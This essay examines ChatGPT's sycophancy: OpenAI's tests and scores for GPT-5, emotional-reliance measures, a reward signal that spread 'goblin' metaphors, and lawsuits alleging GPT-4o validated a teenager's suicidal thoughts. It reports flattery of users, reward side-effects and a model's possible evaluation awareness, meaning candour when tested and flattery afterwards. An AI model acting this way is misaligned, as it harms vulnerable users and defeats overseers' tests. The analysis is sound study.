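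ChatGPT is a product, and calling it a suck-up treats it as a person. A human sycophant wants something, remembers who rewarded them and could decide to behave better. We can't infer any of this about a model from the way it writes. The comparison can also mislead people, for instance by encouraging them to accept a chatbot's apology as a sign that the fault is gone.

But people needed a name for the pattern before they had a test for it. "Yes-man" is more useful than the testers' sense that the model felt slightly off, because people know how a yes-man behaves and can think of ways to expose one, such as presenting a weak plan, a false claim or a decision made in anger. The word works as a hypothesis about what the model will do next. The studies of separate kinds of sycophancy are a good reason to test each prediction separately rather than infer one result from another.

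Another objection is that character words shift blame from the company to the model. Calling ChatGPT a sycophant makes the fault seem to lie with software, which can't delay a launch, answer a subpoena or compensate anyone. Engineering terms can have the same effect, since "the signal was too weak" leaves out who weakened it, but a moral word more strongly suggests that the culprit is already known.

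Blame can extend beyond the model to OpenAI, just as people who discover a yes-man in an office usually want to know who hired and promoted him. OpenAI chose the rewards and approved the release. Words like "careless" apply more literally to those decisions than "disingenuous" does to a reply, because people made the decisions and could have decided otherwise. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* asks whether a company audits conversations that involve self-harm or delusions, whether it has studied the effects on children, and whether its internal notes and presentations reflect that research. The answers could show whether the company was careless or manipulative, which nobody can tell from the model's replies.

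The hardest objection to answer is that character words provide no threshold for release. "Too obsequious" is not a number, and people draw the line in different places. The survey by Ye and colleagues gives an idea of how far apart they are. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean that experts agreed perfectly. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average rating from a panel of *k* people as

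*kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)*,

where *r* is the reliability of one person. For all 106 experts it comes to 0.96, which matches the figure in the survey. For a panel of five it is only 0.53, and reaching 0.8 would take 18 people. OpenAI's testers might agree more closely, because they talk to an actual model while the experts rated one-line descriptions. But the figures suggest that a few people's impressions can start an investigation more safely than they can settle one.

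Technical and legal language doesn't supply a threshold by itself either. Legislators in California and New York have proposed bills that define excessive sycophancy by its consequences. California's SB 1119 covers behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Ye and colleagues object that this definition doesn't specify which behaviours have that effect. Experiments like Cheng and colleagues' could help identify them, but somebody would still have to decide whether a half-point fall in people's willingness to make amends counts as impairment.

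A threshold must also specify which behaviour it covers. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models can have the same sycophancy score because one seeks approval and the other avoids conflict, and that the same fix may not work for both. Similarly, Naveed and Fain's mildly and strongly sycophantic versions validated users equally often, in 94 per cent of replies. But when the researchers presented the same dispute from each side, the strongly sycophantic version told both parties they were not at fault in 63 per cent of cases, and the mildly sycophantic one did so in 41 per cent. A release test that measured only validation would have given the two versions the same score.

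## How ChatGPT's personality was tested, adjusted and disputed after the rollback

### Sycophancy scores for GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, three months after promising to test new models for sycophancy, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 and published sycophancy scores for both. It had also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring the model's replies in conversations that resembled ordinary use and using the scores as a reward signal. This signal discouraged the sycophancy that user ratings had encouraged in April.

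On the offline test, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering 0.040. Emmett Shear might have expected the reasoning version to do best, since he thought models needed privacy to work out how to be both honest and polite. But the gap between the two GPT-5 versions is small and they differ in other ways, so the private reasoning may have had nothing to do with it.

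OpenAI also scored a random sample of replies to real users for sycophancy in early A/B tests. Compared with the latest GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common in replies to free users and 75 per cent less common in replies to paying users. OpenAI used A/B testing much better here than in April, because it could now count a flattering reply as a fault even if the user liked it.

The figures are still hard to interpret. OpenAI did not explain what a score of 0.145 means, how it decided that a reply was sycophantic, or what score would have stopped the release. It reported how much the prevalence of sycophantic replies fell, but not the prevalence itself. A 69 per cent fall would leave 3.1 per cent of replies sycophantic if GPT-4o's rate had been 10 per cent, but 0.31 per cent if it had been 1 per cent.

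Another risk is that a model trained on one sycophancy score and tested with a similar one will learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the scoring method detects. OpenAI did not specify whether it used the same method for training and testing. Steven Adler had raised a similar worry about the emergency system prompt, and it applies more strongly to training.

### Later tests of emotional reliance

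OpenAI soon added tests for related harms. Its October 2025 addendum to GPT-5's safety report covered conversations with people in distress. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that an updated version of the model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted.

By the release of GPT-5.2 that December, OpenAI was reporting scores for mental health and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The scores in the table show how often the model avoided replies that broke OpenAI's rules, so higher is better. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average use.

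| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.915 | 0.955 |

GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, did far worse on both tests than GPT-5.1 Instant, which answers at once, so private reasoning did not reliably protect vulnerable users. These tests also can't replace a sycophancy test, because a model can tell the owner of the candle business that the plan is brilliant, which may cost the owner $30,000, without breaking any rule about mental health or dependence.

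By 2026 OpenAI's reports covered more dangerous abilities. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) assessed whether the company's new models had reached a "High" threshold in cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had defined those thresholds in advance, but it had not publicly defined one for sycophancy when it released GPT-5.

In the September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, limits what its alignment evaluations can show. The problem applies to any behaviour test. A model that recognised a sycophancy test, for example, could be candid about the candle plan during the test and flatter real customers afterwards. Scoring a random sample of real conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, partly solves the problem, because nothing in them marks them as a test.

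### Anthropic's figures for personal advice

Anthropic has reported Claude's rates of sycophancy as well as improvements in them. In a 2026 study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, it found sycophancy in 38 per cent of those about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships.

Those numbers look alarming beside OpenAI's, but the two companies counted different things. OpenAI sampled single replies, and Anthropic's percentages are of whole conversations. Suppose that one sycophantic reply is enough to make a conversation count, and that each reply has an independent 5 per cent chance of being sycophantic. A conversation with ten replies then has a

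*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent*

chance of containing at least one. A model could therefore be candid in 19 replies out of 20 and still have a rate like Anthropic's for spirituality.

The breakdown by subject is more useful than either total. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's conversations are about relationships, and the chatbot is sycophantic in 25 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is then about 1.5 per cent. If an update doubled the rate for relationships to 50 per cent, the overall rate would rise only to about 2 per cent, and a company that watched the average might overlook the change. OpenAI said after the rollback that personal advice had not been a primary focus of its testing. Testing a random sample of all replies could easily give such advice too little attention again.

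### An independent audit of ChatGPT and delusions

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in long conversations about conspiracies, grandiose or paranoid beliefs, and pseudoscience. The researchers wrote 14 opening messages and had another model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. They tested each opening message on both models, in ChatGPT and through the API, the connection that software developers use. This produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies.

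Two research assistants graded every reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones: sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcing a delusion. They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. The main measure is

*(sum of the strengths) / (number of turns)*.

If a 20-turn conversation contained four instances of strength 2 and two of strength 1, for example, its score would be 10/20, or 0.5.

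In ChatGPT, GPT-5's score for bad behaviour was about two-thirds lower than GPT-4o's, close to the fall in sycophancy that OpenAI reported. The match is partly luck, since the audit covered other behaviours and used conversations designed to go wrong, but the result is still useful outside evidence that the improvement was real. GPT-5 was only slightly better on the good behaviours, and Kirgis and colleagues conclude that it remained sycophantic and rarely challenged the user.

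Nearly all tests of chatbots use the API, but Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as it did in ChatGPT. In ChatGPT it referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API, though the difference was smaller. A researcher who used only the API would therefore have overstated how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o for ordinary users. When Kirgis and colleagues tested one API model again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed, although its name was the same.

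The audit is small, and this kind of behaviour is hard to grade. The two assistants' scores correlated at 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the overall measures, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers used temporary chats, which kept one conversation from affecting the next but excluded the stored memories that OpenAI had found could make sycophancy worse. They tested the GPT-4o of late 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the April update.

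### The protest over GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that the new model was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says some users had become attached to the model, which was known for its "people-pleasing communication style".

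In April, people had used nearly the same description as an insult. The model users mourned in August was closely related to the April update, which had been gone for more than three months, and was almost three times as sycophantic as GPT-5 in OpenAI's own test.

Some of the protesters probably missed being flattered, but that may not explain every complaint, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. GPT-5 flattered less, had a different tone, and replaced a model whose habits people knew well. Somebody who had talked to GPT-4o every evening for a year might have missed it even if it had always been candid. According to OpenAI (2026), the subscribers who asked for GPT-4o said they preferred its "conversational style and warmth" and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new model. Fortune (2025) notes that some users thought the changes meant to reduce sycophancy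 had gone too far.

OpenAI could have tested whether the users who protested the loss of GPT-4o wanted its warmth or its flattery. It could have offered them a model with GPT-4o's warmth and GPT-5's candour, without telling them which model it was. If they liked it as much as GPT-4o, they had wanted the warmth, but if they still preferred GPT-4o whenever it praised a weak plan, they had wanted the flattery.

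The protest also counts against Kelsey Piper's "New Coke" theory that people tire of flattery. These users had talked to GPT-4o for months and wanted it back. They may have been a small minority, but they were long-term users who were willing to pay, so giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI had promised, would have favoured them.

The people who called GPT-4o a suck-up and the people who called it a friend both used the language of character, attributing a stable disposition to it. They may even have been describing the same replies, because replies that always take the user's side in a quarrel can seem servile to a bystander and loyal to the user.

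### Presets, warmth and the "Code Orange" memo

Within about a week of launching GPT-5, OpenAI made it warmer. It added small touches such as "Good question" and said its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy. Telling everyone "Good question" is as uninformative as GPT-4o's praise in April, although it does much less harm than praising a business plan.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to employees, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who cite four people with access to the message. Turley wrote that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure yet and that users were not connecting with the safer version of the chatbot. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

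The memo set a usage target less than six months after OpenAI withdrew the April update, which the same kind of measure had favoured. Commercial pressure had outlasted the rollback, as Esben Kran and Sean Goedecke had both expected. The target doesn't prove that OpenAI went back to training for flattery, since employees could have met it with better search or faster replies.

OpenAI responded publicly by giving users more choice. By the end of the year they could pick a style such as Friendly, Candid or Quirky and separately adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI says feedback from users who liked GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The Oxford experiment on warm models is a good reason to ask whether choosing Friendly leads to fewer warnings as well as a change in tone, even though those models became warm through training, not through a setting.

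On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use the model in custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers kept access through the API.

The company justified the decision on the grounds that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because free users had not been able to choose it since August. If 5 per cent of users had access, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it. Even so, the vast majority had moved on to other models. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes others trying to recreate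 GPT-4o, and cites a psychologist who attributes the difficulty of letting go to "feel-good hormones".

### The goblins

OpenAI's presets caused an unexpected problem. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI explained the cause in *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, exactly a year after its first post on sycophancy.

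The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked the team to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not seem alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern.

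Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins appeared in replies to users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt instructed the model to be "unapologetically nerdy" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy replies contained, on average, about 78 times as many as other replies did.

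The prompt alone could not explain why the habit was growing. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare replies to the same task with and without the creatures. It found that one reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, gave higher scores to replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training went on, goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the prompt. OpenAI suggests that the habit spread in a loop:

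1. The reward favoured playful replies, some of which mentioned goblins.
2. The model therefore mentioned goblins more often.
3. OpenAI used some of the model's replies as examples in later supervised fine-tuning.
4. The next model learned the habit from those examples, whether or not anyone had asked it to be nerdy.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. That model mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the creatures. The business professor Ethan Mollick responded to that instruction with "AIs are weird," as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

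The goblins and the April flattery had similar causes. Both times, OpenAI rewarded something it wanted, and the reward also favoured something it did not want. Because both faults were in the weights, OpenAI used a prompt when it needed a quick repair. But the April signal came from users, who may really have liked the flattery. Nobody had asked for goblins, which OpenAI's own reward for playfulness happened to favour, so keeping users' ratings out of training, as Ryan Lowe and Emmett Shear recommended, would not have prevented them.

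The goblins also weaken the argument that offering a style as a preset keeps it out of the default. OpenAI trained the Nerdy style for a small share of replies, and part of it spread to replies that didn't use it. If a reward for a friendly personality slightly favoured agreement, that tendency could spread in the same way. It would be much harder to find, because an engineer can search the training data for "goblin" but not for a missing warning about a monthly loss of $4,000.

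### How the rules changed

OpenAI's Model Spec kept its rule that the assistant should help users and not flatter them. In October 2025 the company added a section on people's ties to the rest of the world, which tells the model not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. The old rule could miss this kind of harm, because a chatbot might be candid with a lonely user and still become the only one they talk to.

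Anthropic published the current version of its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, in January 2026. It treats sycophancy mainly as a failure of care. Claude should not flatter people or foster reliance on itself when this is not in their genuine interest, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. It should also be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and the kind reply to the candle entrepreneur is an example of this.

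Anthropic's constitution also proposes testing reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. GPT-4o's admirers are a hard case for that test because many had reflected on their reliance at length, in public, and endorsed it wholeheartedly. Anthropic could answer that someone who depends on a flatterer is badly placed to judge the dependence, but then someone other than the user would have to apply the test.

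### Sycophancy as a design defect

Lawyers had meanwhile begun to describe the model's character as a product defect. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that GPT-4o encouraged and validated whatever Adam told it, including his most self-destructive thoughts, and gave him information about suicide methods. According to the complaint, when he wrote that life was meaningless, ChatGPT answered that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way".

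The Raines allege that OpenAI designed several features to make people dependent, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", memory, humanlike mannerisms and constant availability. Their lawsuit echoes Goedecke's "dark pattern" criticism by alleging that OpenAI engineered the flattery to win users' trust, draw out personal disclosures and keep conversations going.

Under California law, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines claim that GPT-4o fails both tests. The defects they formally list are conflicting instructions that kept the model from recognising suicide planning, the lack of an automatic way to end dangerous conversations, and "engagement-maximizing features" that created dependency. The list doesn't use the word "sycophancy" and covers it only as one of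 those features.

That is probably wise, because a jury would find it hard to decide how much validation is too much but could easily understand the complaint's comparison with copyright. The Raines say that ChatGPT automatically refused to reproduce song lyrics, but that no safeguard ended the conversation with Adam even though OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

The complaint also cites OpenAI's published test results, in which GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests but scored 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. The Raines argue that OpenAI had tested the model in the conditions where it was safest. Their argument has some merit, since the flattery problem in April also wasn't apparent in single replies. But OpenAI deliberately made the newer, multi-turn test harder, so the length of the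 conversations can't account for the whole difference.

### OpenAI's defence and the progress of the case

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also attributed the harm to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, according to the filing quoted in IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*.

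OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted selectively from the chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. The Decoder notes that an OpenAI developer had recently called the model "insufficiently aligned".

The 100 referrals are important evidence, but they don't rule out sycophancy. The Raines acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis resources, but allege that it then carried on with the conversation. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o in ChatGPT suggested outside help about as often as GPT-5 did, but behaved much worse in other respects. A court would need the full transcripts to see what came after each referral.

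In late January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases all allege that GPT-4o is a defective product. Coordination means that one court will handle their common questions before trial, not that the court accepts the allegation.

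In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, which they expected to be added to the existing cases.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June, the same month 42 attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight new suits share long identical passages and mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming its products were safe.

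The states cite the sycophancy of some models, and their imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependency. The Raines have to connect the design of GPT-4o to one death, whereas the states' main charge concerns the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what its products did. The company's internal messages may therefore matter more to the states' case than any conversation with a user. Records of what testers reported before the April release, and of who read the reports, would be especially relevant.

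### Harm from GPT-4o and harm from the April update

News reports and lawsuits often conflate the April update with GPT-4o in general. The Raines' complaint, for example, quotes OpenAI's admission about "disingenuous" responses, from its post of 29 April, as evidence that GPT-4o was sycophantic. OpenAI was describing the April update, which it began to release 13 days after Adam Raine died.

This doesn't defeat the claim, because Altman's criticism of sycophancy also covered the March version, which Adam could have used for the last two weeks of his life. But the Raines' legal complaint describes harmful conversations going back to late 2024, with older versions of GPT-4o about which OpenAI made no such admission. To prove that those versions were sycophantic, the Raines will need the transcripts or tests of the versions.

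Other cases concern events after the update. The suit that Fortune describes involves a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. It alleges that OpenAI had "deliberately engineered" GPT-4o to be sycophantic and had instructed it not to challenge false premises. The man had been talking to ChatGPT for months, so he may have used the April update for a few days, but he kept using other versions long after OpenAI withdrew it.

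OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and first replaced it 451 days later. The April update was in use for about five of those days, or 1.1 per cent. If daily use of ChatGPT had been constant, the update would have had to be about 90 times as harmful per day as the other versions to cause half of the total harm.

The withdrawn version of GPT-4o may well have been worse than the others, and five days are enough for someone to stop taking medication or resign from a job. To measure the harm, OpenAI could identify which version wrote each reply and compare conversations from 25 to 28 April with those from the weeks before and after. It could check whether replies that endorsed delusions or encouraged such decisions became more common that weekend, and whether they returned to their earlier level after the rollback. That earlier level matters more to most of the people now suing, because nearly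 all of their conversations were with versions that OpenAI never withdrew for flattery.
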